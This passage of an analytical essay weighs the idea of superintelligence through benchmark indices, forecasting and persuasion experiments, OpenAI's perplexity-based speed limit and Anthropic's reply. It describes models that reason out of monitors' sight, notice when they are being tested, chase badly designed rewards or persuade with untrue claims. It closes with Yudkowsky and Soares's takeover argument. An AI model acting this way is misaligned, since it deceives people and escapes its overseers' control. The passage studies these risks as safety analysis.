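The AI Futures Project agrees that restrictions are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but doubts that they will hold much beyond it. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and not-Mossad, and says that a good password is enough against not-Mossad but nothing works against Mossad. Organisations that face enemies as capable as Mossad also check whether their own staff are loyal, and the AI Futures Project would rather have AI that isn't inclined to attack than rely on restrictions to stop it. But intelligence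 agencies also limit what their loyal staff can see, so the comparison supports using both methods. The comparison also assumes that the AI is hostile, which depends on its propensities and can't be inferred from its capabilities.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people without technology, they are in a sense already superintelligent, and AI will extend their abilities further.

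oliviahelens answers that this is true by construction. If people can always copy the AI's answer, then a team of people and AI can never do worse than the AI alone:

team's score ≥ AI's score

The team's score includes the AI's ability, however good the AI becomes. The difference between the two sides' scores is more informative because it measures what the people contribute.

In chess, a person working with a computer no longer has an advantage over the computer alone. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that a centaur would beat the strongest computer. According to oliviahelens, the human had stopped being useful to the team around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can now do little better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed, which they think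 matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

oliviahelens's counterexample is protein structure, where human accuracy had stalled at about 40% and AlphaFold reached about 90%. Thinking for longer had not closed that gap. Mathematics is less clear, because people steered the Navier–Stokes agents and nobody has measured how much that helped.

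Counting the AI's abilities as the team's also assumes that the AI will cooperate. A chess player can rely on a chess program because it isn't working against the player. But whether people can keep control of an AI depends partly on whether it will cooperate, so taking cooperation for granted assumes part of the answer.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises the same problem about work. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and it isn't obvious what they would do if AI took that over too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Specifying is hard, as anyone who has commissioned software knows. These jobs will make people safer only as long as the people doing them notice things the AI would have missed.

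### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, gives a different reason not to focus on the intelligence of a single machine. In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed that superintelligent AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job, with one of them developing new services. AI could then improve AI very quickly without any one agent that had its own goals and rewrote itself. In the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler questions whether such self-improvement involves a "self".

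Drexler would control these abilities the way people already organise large projects, with delegation, review and clear lines of authority. A city that needs flood defences could ask several AI systems for competing designs and have others look for faults. The council would choose a design, and further systems would build it in stages, each with its own budget and an inspection before the next began. None of these systems would run the project, even though each might be a far better engineer than any person.

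The whole collection might well count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. A single agent with the same abilities and the city's bank details would also count, and it would be much more worrying. We can distinguish the two cases by describing who can authorise what, but not by calling them superintelligent.

The arrangement is weaker if the designers and the inspectors are copies of the same model, because they may miss the same fault. A city in a hurry might also prefer a single agent, which is quicker and easier to manage. Narayanan and Kapoor call having AI do larger tasks from end to end an ever-present temptation, although they expect the resulting accidents to discourage people from doing it.

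### What reasoning cannot recover

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe a limit, unrelated to permissions, on decisions that depend on facts nobody has observed. Their two main examples are missing survey answers and the choice between medical treatments. When a patient takes one drug, nobody can observe what the other would have done.

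Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness (the numbers are invented). Doctors gave 600 of them drug A, and 60% recovered. They gave the other 400 drug B, and 75% recovered. The hospital wants to pick one drug for everybody. B looks better, but the doctors may have given it to the patients who were less ill.

To compare the drugs fairly, the hospital needs to know how all 1,000 patients would have done on each. It knows that 360 patients recovered on A. It can't know how the 400 who took B would have done on A, and the answer could be anything from none of them recovering to all of them. A's true recovery rate is therefore somewhere between 36% and 76%. In general:

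lowest possible rate = (recovery rate among those who took the drug) × (share who took it)

highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + (share who did not take it)

For B, the same calculation gives a range from 30% to 90%. The ranges overlap, so either drug could be better. Records of a million patients, treated in the same way, would give the same ranges.

The hospital can narrow them only by assuming something about the outcomes it didn't see. It might assume, for instance, that if the patients who didn't take a drug had taken it, their recovery rate would have been within 10 percentage points of the rate among those who did.

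| Largest difference the hospital allows between the two groups | Drug A | Drug B | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 36–76% | 30–90% | Unknown |
| 20 points | 52–68% | 63–87% | Unknown |
| 10 points | 56–64% | 69–81% | B |
| No difference | 60% | 75% | B |

The better choice changes at 15 points, so a hospital that can defend a smaller figure should choose B. One that can't has to decide under uncertainty, and Dominitz and Manski point out that experts have no agreed rule for doing this. With no limit on the difference, a hospital that wants the best worst case should choose A, because its worst case is 36%, compared with 30% for B. A hospital that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret should choose B, because it could miss out on up to 54 points (90 − 36) with A but at most 46 (76 − 30) with B. Both rules are reasonable, and a more intelligent hospital would still have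 to choose between them.

Dominitz and Manski conclude that AI on its current path won't beat people at this kind of problem. They note that published machine-learning methods mostly fill the gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, as in the bottom row of the table. This is a fair criticism of the methods, but it doesn't show much about the best AI systems, which can read Manski's papers and calculate the ranges above as easily as a student can. And since the limit applies to both people and machines, it can't show that machines will never do better than people. Dominitz and Manski allow that some future kind of AI may find an approach no human can yet imagine.

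Their example does show why extra intelligence can stop helping. A merely competent doctor could answer the question by running a proper trial, in which the hospital assigned the drugs by coin toss, but this would take willing patients, official permission and several months. A superintelligent system might design a cheaper trial, or guess which old records would show why the doctors chose B, but it would still need someone to give it access to those records.

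### Forecasting

Election polls have the same problem. In one American poll from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski analysed, fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those who responded supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's true support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor made checkable predictions in two areas, forecasting and persuasion. They wrote in 2025 that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their reason was that both areas contain a lot of irreducible error, and that people are already close to the limit it sets.

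Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. For an election that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the second part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, so even a superintelligence could do only slightly better than that person on such a question.

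But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can tell which of two situations the candidate is in. The first occurs three times out of four and gives the candidate a 90% chance of winning, while the second gives a 10% chance, so the average is still 70%. The best possible score is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, less than half of the 0.21 that looked irreducible. We can't tell whether this extra information exists by watching how well people forecast.

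The AI Futures Project argues that there is no reason for the limit of ability to be at the human level. The best forecasters of the 1980s were professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams and weighting methods improved on their results. At any of these stages, an observer could have concluded that people had reached the limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a favorable example and that the room left for improvement may be small.

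The results so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's wording more than their critics expected. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. AI has caught up with a trained team but has not meaningfully outperformed it. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. That is impressive, but the human entrants are not a trained team, luck helps decide who wins a large contest, and many Metaculus questions are not about geopolitics.

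The trend supports their view less well. The gap between the professionals and the AI team was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. In May 2026, oliviahelens was still citing a projection that AI would match the best human forecasters on a different test by mid-2027. A tie could mean that both sides have reached the limit, but it would also appear for a season or two while AI overtook people. If the AI team is still level after several more seasons, the limit becomes the better explanation.

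### Persuasion

At first sight, the persuasion results clearly contradict the prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

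The table gives the average shift in agreement in percentage points, compared with people who had a neutral chat about something else.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

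The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one made about 12, and the number of these claims predicted persuasion very well. Their accuracy mattered little, and participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

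So speed explained much of the result in an area Narayanan and Kapoor had picked themselves, though they had set speed aside as irrelevant in most areas. Their idea that people are near the limit of persuasion also looks wrong, at least for text conversations with strangers. The experiment did not test people working with AI, because it disabled copying and pasting; a canvasser who pasted in AI-written replies could presumably have matched the AI.

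This does not refute the prediction as they worded it, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest. The fourth experiment came closer, by letting each participant give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an older test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. The objection applies even more strongly to £1, and Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the donation as low-stakes.

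An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their beliefs. But signing a petition isn't against one's interest either. oliviahelens considers the prediction already falsified and mentions reports linking chatbots to several suicides. Those cases involve the most serious harm to oneself, but they don't compare the chatbots with a trained human, and human cults and fraudsters have also led people to ruin. A direct test would compare how many people an AI and experienced con artists each harmed, and no ethics committee would approve it. The closest evidence may eventually come from fraud records.

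The skill the experiments measured may also matter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Getting someone to act against their own interest would usually take manipulation. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments was instructed to provide information, and it did so, though not always truthfully.

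Even the large effects faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the donation effect was gone.

The November 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, shows more clearly how little influence a capable system can have. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by 1.

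The experiment measured opinions and had no human persuaders, so it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But it does support their view that ability alone is a poor guide to impact. A chatbot cannot make people sit down for a debate in ordinary life, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments and found none, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. This is only partly reassuring, because a competent covert campaign would try to leave no evidence.

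A shift of one percentage point can also matter, because in a country with 50 million voters it is half a million people, and some elections are decided by far fewer. To sway that many, someone would need every voter to use the same slanted chatbot for weeks, and very few companies have close to that reach.

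## Whether one measure of general ability predicts untested tasks

Researchers have now measured AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion fairly well, but a company about to deploy a system must also consider the many tasks nobody has tested it on. Calling the system "superintelligent" can help predict how it will do on those tasks only if systems that are better at some tasks tend to be better at others.

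Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single *general factor*, usually written g, accounted for much of the variation in their marks. This work led to factor analysis, a method of searching for a few hidden quantities that could have produced most of the differences in a table of scores.

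### A small example

The scores below are invented. Five AI models have taken tests in coding, maths and law, and four of them have also taken tests in chemistry and in spotting forged invoices.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Law | Average of these three | Chemistry | Forged invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
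| D | 70 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models that do well in coding also tend to do well in maths and law. The correlations between these tests are between 0.86 and 0.96, where 0 would mean no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The simplest factor model describes each score like this:

score = the test's average + loading × g + remainder

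Here g is the model's general level, the loading is how strongly the test depends on g, and the remainder is everything else, such as luck or a skill specific to that test. To estimate g, an analyst puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This method is principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but does not model the noise in each test separately. In this table, the weighted sum accounts for 94% of the variation in the three tests. The weights are almost equal, so the plain average approximates g well.

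In chemistry, the other four models each scored 5 points below their own average, so E will probably score about 75. On forged invoices, the models' scores are almost unrelated to their averages. The best guess for E is about 48, but 35 or 60 would not be surprising, and E's excellent results on other tasks don't improve the estimate.

The analyst can tell these two cases apart because four other models have taken both tests. The 94% figure doesn't help, since it describes only the tests used to calculate it. Nobody knows the loading of a task that no model has tried, and the general level is useful for predicting performance on it only if the task turns out to be more like chemistry than like forged invoices.

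### Forty-one tests on one scale

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the variation in language models' test scores. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found one factor, which accounted for 85% of the variation. In the same year Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto attempted the harder task of predicting results they had held back. Among about 100 public models, one dimension accounted for around 80% of the variation. Using a few such dimensions, they could predict from ordinary tests how well GPT-4 would do at multi-step agent tasks.

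Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A collection that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show a strong general factor, because the huge ones are better at nearly everything. When the models are of similar quality, their particular strengths matter more.

The best-known measure of this kind today is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Models eventually get nearly everything right on any given test, which then stops distinguishing between them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* presents the index as a way to follow progress for longer than a single test allows. Epoch AI now combines 41 tests, linking them through models that have taken more than one. If a 2024 model took both an old test and a new one, its two results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then place a 2026 model that took only the new test on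 the same scale as a 2023 model that took only the old one.

The calculation estimates each model's ability C at the same time as each test's difficulty D and slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a test had D = 140 and a = 0.2, the predicted score would be 12% for a model at 130, 50% for one at 140, and 88% for one at 150. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* includes such curves, so a model's index can be used to predict its score on a test the model hasn't taken. The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

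In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the scores implied by a model's index closely matched its real scores on 39 tests. In a comparison of 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. If ability roughly follows a bell curve, the better of two models on one test is also better on another about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. A model's lead on a maths test is almost as informative about a coding test as about a second maths test, since the correlation is 0.79 for tests in the same category (about 80% of the time) and 0.68 for tests in different categories (about 75%).

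This is good evidence for a general factor, and Genewein and colleagues consider linking tests in this way a sound basis for extrapolation. But a guess about which of two models is better at a new task would still be wrong about one time in four. The close match on 39 tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the index includes those tests. And after removing the general dimension, Epoch AI still found a pattern in what remained, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

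Even if the index ranks models correctly, it doesn't measure how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. A ten-point gain at the bottom of the index may therefore be a different amount of improvement from a ten-point gain at the top. This makes it hard to use the index to judge whether an AI exceeds people "greatly", as the concept of superintelligence requires.

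Comparing models with people is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 extension of Epoch AI's work, adds human results to the scale and shows that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI. No single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both, so the paper also tries four separate axes of skill. A model can therefore score far above other models without anyone knowing how far above people it is.

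### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Differences in release date can produce much of the correlation between benchmark scores, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 in coding but 30 and 20 in law, while two from 2026 score 70 and 80 in coding but 80 and 70 in law. Within each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower law score, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.92. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes a warning about this effect.

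The most likely reason for the rise over time is that developers have put more effort into everything at once. A company with more money can buy more computing power, but it can also buy better coding exercises, hire lawyers to write legal exercises and pay mathematicians to check proofs. Rich countries likewise have better roads and better hospitals than poor ones because they can pay for both, not because better roads improve medical care. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac raised a similar doubt in 2024, when they found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests but left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement.

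Which explanation is right matters for predicting how a model will do on tasks that nobody has worked on. A single underlying ability should carry over to those tasks, but skills that developers trained separately may not. The explanation doesn't matter for predicting a model's score on next year's coding test, because developers will work on coding next year too. Correlations between popular tests can't show which explanation is right, because developers work on what those tests measure.

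A measure of general ability predicts some dangerous abilities better than others. A high score is a good reason to expect some skill at breaking into computers, because that uses much of the same knowledge as writing software, which every major AI lab works hard to improve. It is a much weaker reason to expect skill at growing a virus in a laboratory, where success may depend on details that nobody has written down.

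### Ten kinds of ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten domains of ability separately, each out of 10 points, and adds the scores into a total. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of factor analysis of human test results. A total of 100 means AGI, so the scale stops well short of superintelligence.

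| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total is out of date, but the pattern of its gains is still informative. It scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and the whole increase came from seven of the ten domains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the ECI rose from 126 to 150 over the same period. GPT-5 was still no better than GPT-4 at storing new memories, so predicting an improvement there from the rise in the ECI would have been wrong.

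A total also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would get 90. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, it would get 0. Neither rule is right for every job, since a translator can start each document afresh, while a bookkeeper who forgets every supplier overnight is a nuisance. (Many agents work around this by keeping notes and rereading them, which is also what forgetful bookkeepers do.)

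A more recent example comes from robotics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines the results behind that average. Astra was excellent at tasks that need some book learning, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The specialised models were better at the precise tasks, so they would probably suit a hospital that needs tubes racked. With a couple more precision tasks in the set, one of them might have come first, so which model ranked as the most "general" depended partly on which tasks the organisers had picked.

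### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* treats this unevenness as normal. It argues that even human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what they evolved to do, such as walking and seeing, and poor at much else, but they don't notice because they judge one another by human standards. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but any decent chess program can beat him.

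Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that no brain has enough of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply is correct but does little to weaken the concept of superintelligence, which is about outperforming people in the domains that interest them. A machine could therefore count as superintelligent without being able to echolocate, for example.

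The paper also appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well on some problems by making assumptions that hurt it on others. However, the theorem counts all possible problems equally, including a vast number with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share many elements, such as language, arithmetic, and cause and effect, so skill at one can help with another.

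Its argument from cost is better. With a fixed budget, a developer who needs only one skill can spend everything on it, while a developer who wants a thousand has to spread the money. Competition then favours whichever system is best or cheapest at the job. If this is right, some of the most capable systems in a dangerous field may be narrow ones that the general index would miss. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. A regulator who examined only models with a high index could overlook an excellent hacking program that was poor at history. A low general level is therefore a poor reason to skip checking a system for dangerous abilities, even though a high level is a reason to check.

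### A speed limit based on prediction

OpenAI has proposed using a single number, perplexity, to decide how fast AI should advance. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Labs would agree on a first limit and not go beyond it until they could monitor AI well enough. The limits would change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests.

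Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and then, for the one after, 1/8:

log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/8) ÷ 2 = (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers call the log-perplexity "loss" and measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

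OpenAI measures loss mainly on its own internal code. Its figures are easier to picture when converted to the typical probability a model gives the correct next token, which is e^(−loss) if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
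| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached |

A pleasant chatbot and a system that solves famous problems differ by about ten percentage points. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last row but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted where the earlier abilities would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI labs, made the same point more sharply in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

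This history offers some support for a single underlying ability, because OpenAI didn't set out to teach each skill in the table during pretraining. But it covers one lab and a few models, and OpenAI matched the skills to the scores afterwards. It could have matched them in the same way to almost anything that has fallen steadily since 2022.

Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Labs use different test data, no customer needs a low perplexity for its own sake, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. The loss can't reach 0 because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the error that a better model could remove, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%. OpenAI can't yet say which is closer to the truth.

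### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A detailed Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures, which show loss alongside Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

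| Model | Developer | Loss, on the developer's own data | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
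| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's index, like Anthropic's version, ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, at 147 to 137, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. thezvi notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison. Epoch AI's index puts these two models 26 points apart.

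Astra and Fable 5.2 are three points apart on the index, yet Astra's loss is more than three times as high, because each company measures loss on its own data. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The labs could agree to measure on a shared text, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

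Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to distort the measure. A developer near the limit could change the last stage of pretraining, or let the format of its test data drift, and get a worse loss without making its finished product worse. But to get a worse score on a broad index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

The limit might push labs towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without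 writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks labs can also use stronger models as monitors.

Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and add a broad index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### From a low loss to a particular danger

A lower loss could make a dangerous ability more likely without showing that a model has it. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or routine. Suppose that only one token in 10,000 requires real skill at breaking into computers, and that a model goes from giving the correct answer a 1% chance in those places to giving it 50%. Its loss falls by:

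ln(0.50 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0004

According to 机器之心, the difference between Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model is 0.029, over 70 times as much. So a model could gain or lose most of this skill with no visible change in its score. The score also depends on the text used to measure it. If a developer removed everything about dangerous viruses from its training data, the resulting model would have much less knowledge of them but about the same loss on OpenAI's code.

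Reinforcement learning makes pretraining loss a less reliable guide to ability. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, and one could train it to find software flaws while the other trained it to write polite letters. Both models would have the same pretraining loss, because it was measured before this further training began.

A fall in loss is still useful because it warns a lab, before the later training starts, that its old test results may no longer apply. The lab must then work out what to test for, and Pachocki concedes that it may not be testing for the next important ability today. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, finds that even known abilities are harder to measure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills most relevant to AI research. Labs may therefore be more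 tempted to rely on a single number as it becomes harder to check against real tasks.

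## The argument that exceeding human overseers changes what is safe

How safe an AI system is may depend more on how it compares with the people overseeing it than on how it compares with other AI systems, which is what an index of general ability measures. The best case for the concept of superintelligence starts from the comparison with overseers. The fullest version of that case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California.

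Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody chooses the goals it ends up with, and those goals will fit the training rather than the developers' intentions. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that provide none. A system that pursues almost any goal without limit has a use for resources that people need, and a reason to stop people from interfering. They conclude that a superintelligence would win the resulting conflict, leaving its developers no chance to try again.

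Most of this argument is about what an AI is inclined to do, and could be true of a fairly unintelligent machine. Only the last part depends on the AI exceeding people, and it combines four claims. First, people can predict that a much stronger opponent will win, but not how. Second, they can no longer reliably check the AI's work. Third, the results of tests it passed while it was weak may not hold once it could win a conflict. Fourth, a mistake at that point may be permanent.

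### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is the usual example of the first claim. Chess ratings predict a player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, from the player's lead of d points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best people, which gives them an expected score of 0.99 per game. Somebody who knows nothing about chess can therefore predict the result from the ratings, but even a grandmaster can't predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict all of them could play them too, and would be as good as the program.

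If this carries over to AI, a developer can't make a superintelligence safe by listing the ways it might do harm and blocking each one, because the list would leave out whatever the developer hadn't thought of.

But in chess, both sides start with the same pieces, see the whole board and obey the same rules. The best program in the world can't beat a beginner if it has only its king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. We can know this without predicting the program's moves. Outside chess, a system's permissions and opponents affect what it can achieve, and it lacks facts that nobody has recorded, just as people do. Genewein and colleagues, who expect a great deal from superintelligence, still say that it would not be omnipotent.

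Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an open world is worse for the weaker side, since it contains moves the weaker side doesn't know are possible. Aztec soldiers who saw the Spanish arrive in 1519, for example, could not have guessed what a gun did. The example illustrates surprise well, but not the effect of greater intelligence, because the Spanish were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses, thousands of local allies and, before long, smallpox.

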